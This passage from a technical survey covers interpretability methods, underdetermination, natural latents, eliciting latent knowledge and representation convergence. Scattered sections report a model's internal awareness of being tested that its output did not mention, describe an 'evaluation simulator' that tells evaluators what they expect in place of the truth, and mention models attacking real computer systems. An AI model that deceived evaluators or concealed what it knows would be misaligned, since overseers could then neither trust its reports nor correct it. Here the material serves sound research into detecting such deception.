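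If each input produces a different activity pattern in a layer, an unrestricted mapping can assign to each pattern whatever value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When an intervention combines values from two inputs, the mapping can send the combination to a pattern that makes the network give the required answer. The algorithm is then built into the mapping, so the fact that it matches the network is no evidence about how the network works.

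This happened in practice with language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right name is Juana. With a flexible mapping, an algorithm for this task had an IIA of 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear mapping, the algorithm's IIA in the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to 100% only after full training.

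The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names that were not in its training data, it failed. A mapping is therefore much better evidence if it also works on new inputs.

Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store some variables nonlinearly. Like faithfulness for causal graphs, this assumption rules out many candidates but can't be confirmed by the same test. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better fit.

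### Stricter criteria and complete accounts

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, along with evidence that anything it leaves out makes no difference.

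In the invented XOR network, neither algorithm alone would meet this requirement, because each leaves out neurons that can change the output. An account that describes both layers would meet it. For a large model, however, a complete account might be almost as hard to understand as the model itself.

Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued complete accounts of this kind. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully describing a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and more urgent problems had appeared. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less misbehaviour. Recent incidents, including attacks by models on real computer systems, also need investigation.

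One tool for such work translates internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activity and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful description, a description can allow good reconstruction and still be wrong, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

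Cammarata is still hopeful about full explanations, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, they could often do without learned mappings and avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe. But legible neurons would not remove redundancy. Yavuz worked with individual neurons throughout and still found separate groups of them that could each change an answer.

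### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer could use either algorithm for the invented XOR network to work out how to change its output.

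Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a related position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well. They judge progress by measurable results on well-chosen test tasks.

The objection to this view is that a method can succeed on a test task for reasons that do not carry over to the real one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on the test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that are mostly inactive, have failed when the data changed.

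Uniqueness therefore matters when the remaining explanations predict different results for an intervention someone intends to make or a condition the system is likely to encounter. An engineer who wants to change one answer can use any explanation that works, but an auditor who wants to know whether disabling certain neurons will prevent a behaviour has to rule out other ways the network could produce it.

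### Stating what a claim covers

Joshi and colleagues propose that every interpretability claim should specify the quantity it is about, the interventions it covers, and the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as potentially implying a strong causal claim, although some researchers may use it more loosely.

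A typical claim might be "these five attention heads are the model's refusal mechanism". Suppose (the figures are invented) that the evidence comes from 500 harmful requests, of which the model normally refuses 90%. When researchers replace the output of the five heads with its average over harmless requests, the model refuses only 20%. In the form that Joshi and colleagues recommend, the claim becomes:

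- The quantity is the average change in the refusal rate on requests like these 500, which is a fall of about 70 percentage points.
- The intervention replaces the output of all five heads with its average over harmless requests and lets the rest of the model run as usual.
- The evidence cannot show whether the heads decide to refuse, pass on a decision made earlier, or detect harmful content that other parts of the model also use. Nor can it exclude another set of heads whose replacement would have a similar effect.

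The revised claim is weaker, but it is clear what would refute it. It does not cover new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) because the experiment did not include any.

Experiments can settle claims that are this specific. He and colleagues prove that the average number of trials needed to establish a claim is at least

ln(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted probability of error and D* measures how much information each trial gives, on average, against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. With α = 5% and D* = 0.1, at least 30 trials are needed. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the situation of someone who observes only outputs and wants to distinguish two networks that always behave alike.

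Claims close to a threshold take more trials to confirm. Suppose a researcher wants to confirm that some set of heads succeeds in more than 90% of interchange interventions. If the best set's true rate is 92%, this takes about four times as many trials as if it were 94%, because the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89% of their audits took about as many trials as they had predicted. Many claims of this kind require only that some set of at most a given number of heads is enough, and several sets can meet that condition at once.

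### What-if questions that depend on the world

Even a complete and unique account of a predictor would leave some questions about its predictions unanswered. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows this for concept-based predictors, which use named features of an image instead of its pixels. Many researchers hoped such predictors would make it easy to ask how a prediction would change if a feature were different.

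In their example, a predictor rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and a photograph shows a man with both. If someone changes only the "smiling" input, the predictor still rates him as attractive, because his cheekbones are still recorded as high. But smiling also makes cheekbones look higher, so if the man had not smiled, the rating would depend on whether his cheekbones still looked high.

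Suppose that cheekbones look high in 60% of people who are smiling and 30% of those who are not. In one causal model, how a person's cheekbones look without a smile is unrelated to how they look with one, so the man would still have high cheekbones without his smile with probability 30%. (The paper prints 20%, but its stated probabilities give 30%.) In another model, everyone whose cheekbones look high without a smile also has high cheekbones with one, so the probability is 0.3/0.6 = 50%. Both models fit the same data, and the predictor follows the same rule in each.

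Hwang and colleagues prove that passive data determine the answer to such a question, whatever the details of the predictor, only if the predictor uses no features that the changed feature affects. Leaving out cheekbones would make the question about smiling answerable, but it could make the predictions less accurate. A predictor that works directly from the pixels cannot meet this condition, because a smile changes the image. The missing information is about faces, so studying the predictor's internal mechanism would not supply it. Photographs of the same people with and without a smile could supply it, provided that nothing else about them changed.

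## Two agents with the same predictions and different hidden variables

Two predictors can agree about every observation while describing the world in different terms. One might explain bad weather by air pressure, and the other by some quantity we have no word for. Before we can ask whether they disagree about causes, we need to know whether one predictor's hidden variables translate into the other's.

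Philosophers of science have long studied this difficulty in human theories. W. V. Quine argued in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) that different accounts of what lies behind our observations could fit every observation that anyone could ever make. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* mentions a rival to Newton's theory of gravity that has no gravitational field. In that theory, planets move as they do because spacetime is curved, and the predictions are the same as Newton's.

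Bergström explains in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory* that Quine counts two theories as rivals only if we cannot make one logically equivalent to the other by reinterpreting it sentence by sentence. A weather model in millibars and the same model in inches of mercury are therefore not rivals, because they differ only in their units.

### A reply to Quine

In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, Laudan and Leplin (1991) argued that underdetermination matters less than Quine's followers believed, for two reasons. The first is that what we can observe changes. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Either an unseen planet or a flaw in the laws could explain this. Two astronomers calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune with a telescope. The second reason is that theories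 need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, for instance about how instruments work, and these assumptions change too. Theories that nobody can tell apart today may therefore make different predictions later.

The other reason is that theories with identical consequences can have unequal support, because one may follow from a broader theory that has its own evidence. For example, the model in which mercury drives air pressure conflicts with what we know about barometers.

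Defenders of underdetermination answer that Quine's claim applies to whole systems of belief, which already include the theory of the instruments and have no broader theory to support them. They add that even if scientists eventually eliminate each rival, there may always be another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science still want to see an actual rival before they stop believing a theory, and the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics.

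Actual rivals, such as the medical AI's two causal models, are easy to produce with artificial predictors. Laudan and Leplin's second argument is also less useful here. We can use background knowledge to determine which barometer model is true, but a network trained only on weather records may lack that knowledge, so we can't use the argument to determine which model the network has learned.

Another response to underdetermination is that the supposed rivals are one theory formulated in two ways. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, find this response in Einstein's work. According to the physics of 1905, a magnet moving past a stationary conductor created an electric field that drove a current, while a conductor moving past a stationary magnet carried the same current without an electric field. Einstein treated these as two descriptions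 of one situation, in which only the relative motion is real.

The philosopher John Norton argues that if a short proof can show that two theories have the same observable consequences, they are probably variants of one theory. Such a proof must rely on some similarity in their structure, and anything that only one of them contains is probably superfluous. Frost-Arnold and Magnus are more cautious, because later instruments might detect what looks superfluous now. They accept Norton's conclusion only when there is good reason to believe in fewer things than the two theories seem to describe.

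Two causal models have the "same observable consequences" only if they also predict the same results for interventions. The two barometer models don't, so they are different theories rather than one theory in two notations.

### Alice, Bob and the station displays

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under a certain condition, two agents with the same predictions must share a hidden variable, at least up to translation. The agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assign the same probability to every combination of two observables, X₁ and X₂, but each explains the connection between the two with a latent variable of their own. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses.

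Suppose that two displays at a railway station show the platform of the next train. They always show the same number, and each flickers now and then, independently of the other. X₁ is everything that can be seen on the first display, including any flicker, and X₂ is the same for the second. Alice's latent variable is the platform. It has two properties:

- It is a mediator, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value λ: P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).
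- It is redundant, which means that either observable alone determines it: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about a distant one.

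Bob's latent variable might be the train itself. If several trains use each platform, the train is a mediator but not redundant, because the displays do not identify it. Bob's variable still determines Alice's, since each train uses only one platform, but Alice's does not determine Bob's.

By the theorem, every mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose a particular train left both platform 1 and platform 2 possible. Given that train, each display could show either number. The train is a mediator, so the displays are independent given the train, and the first would sometimes show 1 while the second showed 2. But the displays always agree, so the train must leave only one platform possible.

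Alice's variable has to be redundant because Bob has many choices of latent variable, including X₁ itself. Once X₁ is known, nothing about the first display remains uncertain, so nothing is left to correlate with the second display and X₁ is trivially a mediator. With this choice, Bob's variable determines Alice's only if the first display does. He could also have chosen X₂, so the second display must determine Alice's variable too. If Alice's variable were the train, Bob could match all her predictions with a variable that doesn't determine the train.

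Bob's variable has to be a mediator. Otherwise it could be something irrelevant, such as a coin toss in another town, and Alice would learn nothing about the platform from it.

A redundant variable that is not a mediator, such as whether the platform number is odd, would still translate into Bob's terms, but it would leave out some of the information the displays share. A natural latent captures all of that information, because it determines every other redundant variable. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable determines the other's, so the variables differ only in their labels.

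### Majorities and biases

Real observables seldom match as perfectly as the displays, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the mediator has an error of ε_med and the redundant variable an error of ε_red, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias is a mediator because the flips are independent once we know it. But we can't determine the bias from one flip, or even reliably predict another flip. Two flips match only two thirds of the time, so seeing one leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the other.

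Now let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 1,000 flips, and let Alice's hidden variable be the majority outcome in the first batch. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second usually reveals it too. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only when the bias is that close to one half. This has a probability of about 6% and leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. If Bob's hidden variable is the bias, which is an exact mediator, then by the theorem it determines Alice's to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so his variable almost always settles hers.

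The majority outcome is redundant, but it is not a natural latent because it doesn't fully explain how the batches are related. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 as well, and knowing only that heads were in the majority doesn't account for this. The coin's bias does, but it cannot be determined exactly from any finite batch. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from each batch but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

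This conflict disappears if there are only two kinds of coin, which land heads 30% and 70% of the time. The kind of coin is a mediator, and either batch identifies it with near certainty.

### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and the two observables are independent given that feature. Exercise and sleep, which agreed 80% of the time in the earlier example, do not meet this condition. Every combination of the two occurs, so the only feature that always matches is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves them correlated. Alice could use exercise itself as her latent variable, since an observable is always a mediator. But Bob might use sleep instead, and knowing how someone slept leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether they exercised.

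The agents also have to agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and some divisions give tighter guarantees than others. With 1,000 rolls of a biased die, for example, grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 gives a much tighter guarantee than treating each roll as a separate observable.

Many hidden variables are not functions of what anyone observes. A looser definition of a natural latent allows for this by requiring only that, once we have seen one observable, the other gives no further information about the latent variable. In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gives the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, then once we have seen the mirror, checking for goose pimples gives us almost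 no further information about the temperature, though neither observation gives its exact value.

The post argues that wherever such a variable exists, there is also one that each observable nearly determines. In the example, that variable is whether the temperature is above the point at which the mirror changes. If the post is right, the stricter definition excludes fewer cases than it seems to. The original 2025 proof contained a step that its authors could not repair, and they published a new proof in August 2026.

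### A shared variable with different causes

Two agents can disagree about causes even when their latent variables translate perfectly, because the theorem uses only probabilities. Suppose a signal from the control room sets both displays in Alice's model, while in Bob's, staff set the first display, which then sends a signal to the second. Each agent's latent variable is the signal in their own model, and both signals carry the platform number, so the translation is exact.

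If someone changes the first display from 1 to 2 by hand, Alice expects the second to keep showing 1, while Bob expects it to change to 2. Alice's model is a fork and Bob's is a chain, as with the two barometer models.

Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, asks when two causal models with different variables agree about the variables they share. Suppose one model has the single equation E = C, and another adds an intermediate variable D, so that D = C and E = D. Beckers counts them as equivalent with regard to C and E. The number of steps between a cause and its effect is not essential, since we can nearly always find another step between them.

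The definition requires the models to agree on which changes in the shared variables can lead, step by step, to which others, both in general and under each set of background conditions. They must also agree on which values are sufficient to bring about which others. This is much stricter than Markov equivalence. Alice's and Bob's models of the station are not equivalent with regard to the two displays, because only in Bob's model can a change to the first display lead to a change in the second.

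Joseph Halpern's less strict definition requires only that the models predict the same results for every intervention on the shared variables. Beckers considers this too weak. In a simplified version of one of his examples, an alarm sounds if either of two sensors, A and C, is on. In a more detailed model, A switches on a relay if C is off, and the alarm sounds if either the relay or C is on.

The two models predict the same result for every intervention on the sensors. But when both sensors are on, A and C contribute equally to the alarm in the first model, while only C contributes in the second. An investigator asking which sensor set off the alarm would reach a different conclusion with each model, and only an experiment on the relay could show which is right.

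Beckers's definition covers deterministic models without feedback loops. It requires the two models to share some variables, so it cannot supply a translation where none exists. A natural latent might supply one, and we could then use the definition to check whether the translated models agree about causes.

### The weather reporter and its evaluator

Even if a system has a variable that corresponds to ours, it may not report the value truthfully when asked. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its questioners cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem informally in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it mathematically and proves a limit on what training can achieve.

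The main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports. Nobody has measured whether the sun was shining, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can make an informed guess about it.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value under the system's own model, given the system's observations. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that truthfulness and honesty usually coincide for a system that makes near-optimal decisions under every relevant change to its environment, if its observations are enough to determine the answer. This suggests training a system to be honest by rewarding true answers, although developers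 can reward only the answers that their evaluator judges to be true.

Suppose (the details are invented) that the evaluator relies only on the rain gauge and assumes that dry days are sunny and wet days are overcast. The training reports cover 60 dry days and 40 wet days, and this rule happens to be right on all of them. One system answers honestly, while the other, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to believe.

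Then the gauge jams, and every report shows no rain. Both systems have information about the fault that the evaluator lacks. Of the next 100 days, 40 are again overcast, and in this example temperature and wind speed are enough to identify them. The honest system answers "overcast" on those days, while the simulator answers "sunny" every day.

| System and period | True answers | Answers the evaluator approves |
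|---|---|---|
| Honest system, in training | 100 | 100 |
| Evaluation simulator, in training | 100 | 100 |
| Honest system, after the gauge jams | 100 | 60 |
| Evaluation simulator, after the gauge jams | 60 | 100 |

The two systems may have the same causal model of the weather. They differ in their goals, so when the simulator answers "sunny", that isn't evidence that sunshine is probable under its model. Two systems can therefore give different answers without disagreeing about the world.

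The impossibility theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under conditions outside training. If the training strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same answers under every training condition. A system that models the weather perfectly but has the second goal is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy cannot exclude it.

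A second theorem covers an evaluator who already makes mistakes in training. If the system can predict these mistakes from its observations, every system that is optimal by the evaluator's standard is dishonest. For example, if the developers continued training after the gauge jammed, they would penalise the honest system for 40 true answers in every 100. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since an evaluator who misjudged one answer in ten at random would still approve the true answer more often than the false one.

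### Ways around the theorem

The theorem shows that training of this kind cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that evaluation simulators are likely. The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, as they did with the networks that learned modular addition. A method might favour honest systems, but the developers would need evidence of this beyond good behaviour in training, because both kinds of system behave well there.

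Developers can also vary the training conditions more. They could jam the gauge on purpose, record the sunshine with another instrument, and reward the true answer. This would rule out a simulator that copies the mistakes of someone who trusts the gauge, but not one that copies mistakes the developers have not anticipated. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

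The theorem covers only strategies that depend on the system's behaviour, so strategies that use its internal activity might still work. If researchers could read what a system represents about the sunshine, they could reward it for answers that match. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback.

However, a probe could face the same ambiguity as the system. The sunshine and the evaluator's verdict always coincide on the 100 training days, so a probe trained on those days might pick up the system's prediction of the verdict instead of the sunshine. Researchers could tell the two apart using days with a jammed gauge and a known answer. If the probe is simple, testing it would take fewer such days than retraining the whole system.

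Economists have designed payments that make honesty the best strategy, such as scoring rules that reward forecasters for reporting their true probabilities. These work for someone whose goals are already fixed and who will receive the payment. In ELK, training has to shape the system's goals so that it stays honest even when no reward depends on its answer.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This sets aside the problem Alice and Bob face. A more advanced system might have no variable for sunshine, and it would be unclear what an honest answer about sunshine means.

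Natural latents could help in some of these cases. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone streams camera images and laser distance measurements to a human operator, who cannot interpret the laser data. Suppose that either stream alone determines the position of an obstacle, and that the operator's model and the drone's model assign the same probabilities to both streams. Then any latent variable that fully explains the connection between the streams in the drone's model must determine the obstacle's position, however unfamiliar it is to the operator.

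The theorem does not show how to find the translation, and it does not guarantee that the drone will report the position honestly. It also does not apply to the weather reporter's sunshine variable if the separate measurements leave sunshine uncertain, because the variable is then not redundant.

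## Do large models converge on shared concepts, and are they human ones?

If two agents' hidden variables are both natural latents, each can be translated into the other. But nobody knows how often the internal variables of large networks are natural latents, so researchers use a looser test and measure whether separately trained networks organise the same inputs in similar ways. If networks converge, a concept found in one model will probably appear in others, and perhaps in people.

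Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same object.

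Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representation of the captions resembled a vision model's representation of the images.

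"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that models converge because each new task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that suit all the tasks. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents uses similar reasoning, but its tasks are decisions under interventions and its conclusion is about causes. The Platonic hypothesis concerns the joint distribution of events in the world, which usually fits several causal models. Two networks could therefore converge completely on that distribution and still have conflicting causal models.

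### Global similarity and shared neighbours

A network represents an input as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The coordinates of two networks have no common meaning, so researchers compare how each network's points relate to one another.

One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all these relations at once. It calculates how similar each pair of inputs is in each network, then how well the two sets of similarities match:

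CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X holds one network's representation of an input, and the same row of Y holds the other network's representation of that input. Both matrices have each column's average subtracted from it. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets of similarities are proportional.

The other main measure is neighbour overlap. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that appear in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

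The two measures can give very different results. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two networks place six objects along a line:

| | Sparrow | Robin | Car | Van | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network 2 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every object has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But the birds and the vehicles have swapped places, and CKA is only 0.25. The objects form the same groups in both networks, but the groups are arranged differently.

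Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, with k = 10 and 1,024 pairs of images and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model on the same data, which means that the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. That is well above the 0.01 expected by chance but far from a common representation.

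### Whether the global trend is real

Larger models can appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One of the two reasons that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is width, the number of coordinates in a representation. If two networks assigned 1,024 independent random numbers to each of 1,024 inputs, their CKA would be about 0.5. Width does not affect the chance level of neighbour overlap, which depends only on k and the number of inputs.

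The other reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With 24 layers in one network and 32 in the other, there are 768 scores, and the highest will tend to be high even if the networks are unrelated.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs so that captions go with the wrong images, and recalculate the highest score. They repeat this many times and set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A score s above the threshold becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), and a score below it becomes 0.

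Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

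Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. Chance CKA is much higher in some layers than in others, and the layers where it is highest set the threshold for the highest score, even if the highest real score comes from other layers. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. After calibration, the small model scores 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 and the larger one 0.20/0.70 = 0.29. This reverses their order, although the larger model's original score may come from layers where chance is low.

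Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with each vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in the Pythia family, where the scores rose faster with size than the thresholds did. Calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family when the researchers instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the networks or at the end. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

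Their evidence is also limited because two of the model families contain only three sizes, too few to rule out chance. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models when the data were prepared as Huh and colleagues had done, by limiting extreme values. When Shi and colleagues only scaled each representation to the same length, both trends reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The trend in shared neighbours may therefore be less reliable than its survival under calibration suggests.

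### How detailed the agreement is

With only 1,024 images to choose from, a photograph's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, so two networks can pick the same neighbour simply because there is nothing better. When Koepke and colleagues searched up to 15 million image–caption pairs, the overlap between the networks' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car, so the two models make reasonable but different choices.

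The overlap stayed about the same when k grew with the collection, staying at 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that overlap rises as language models improve, but levels off for recent models.

Shi and colleagues object that ten nearest neighbours cover a much smaller region in a large collection, so the overlap falls at least partly because the comparison tests finer detail. In their own measurements, the size of the fall depended on which networks they compared. When they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90%. The overlap between pairs of vision models fell by more than half, but for language models that differed only in their random starting point it hardly changed. Overlap therefore does not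 always fall as a collection grows, and these results are compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that vision and language models share little fine detail.

Another proposal is that networks share large-scale relations as well as small-scale ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connects the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every input. More capable models had more links in common, even after calibration, but the trend weakened as the researchers required the lengths of the links to match more closely. But such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In Shi and colleagues' tests, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so the result mostly repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours.

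*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why networks match better on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them. It proposes that a network represents an object approximately as a weighted sum of its attributes. A robin might be the sum of "bird", "small" and "red". An object has the same attributes whichever network represents it, but the weights depend on the network. Two networks can therefore both place robins near sparrows, because the birds share many attributes, but at different distances.

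To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract attribute-like features from many networks. These features often matched across networks better than the original representations did. Language models also agreed more closely with text-embedding models about common words than about rare ones, as we would expect if limited data makes representations noisy. If this explanation is right, separately trained models should differ most on concepts that rarely appear in training data.

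### Similarity before and after an answer

Usama and Chang (2026) conclude in *Convergence Without Understanding* that language models encode problems alike but reason about them differently. They tested 16 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between the models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

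The baselines make this conclusion less secure. Networks with the same designs but random weights had a higher average CKA than the trained models (0.864 against 0.612) and higher neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435). The high similarity before the decision point is therefore hardly above what untrained networks show, and it may come more from the transformer design than from anything the models learned. Usama and Chang also report raw CKA scores, which a small sample of inputs can inflate in wide networks. In a separate analysis, they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274.

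The models were also more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. A high similarity score is therefore not evidence that the models have understood something correctly.

Shared information also does not necessarily affect a model's answers. A probe trained to detect correct answers in one model was right 66% of the time in another, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result. When the researchers removed the part of the activity that the probe used, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the selection of problems.

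The main averages come from 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two more models, with about 70 billion parameters each, served only to check the comparison between hard and easy problems. All 16 are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, and more capable models may differ from each other in other ways.

### Nearly equal outputs from different representations

One might expect two networks to have similar representations if they give almost the same probabilities for every input. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this need not be so. Their result covers networks that calculate probabilities as most classifiers and language models do:

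P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the representation of the input x, and g(y) is a list of output weights for the label or next word y. The model assigns y a higher probability when f(x) and g(y) are more closely aligned.

If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs, and their representations use every available dimension, a linear transformation turns one representation into the other. Many similarity scores can still fall short of a perfect match, because some linear transformations lower them. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 and dividing the matching output weights by 10 leaves every probability unchanged, but CKA, one of these scores, is only 0.71 between the old and new representations.

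*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) therefore argues that a claim about representations should specify which transformations count as mere changes of description. The two versions of this network have equivalent representations by Nielsen and colleagues' standard, but not by the standard built into CKA.

The guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly equal. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the differences in log probability, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose two networks both give a photograph a 99.9% chance of showing a truck. The first gives a ship 0.09% and a horse 0.01%, and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, although the networks disagree by a factor of nine about both alternatives.

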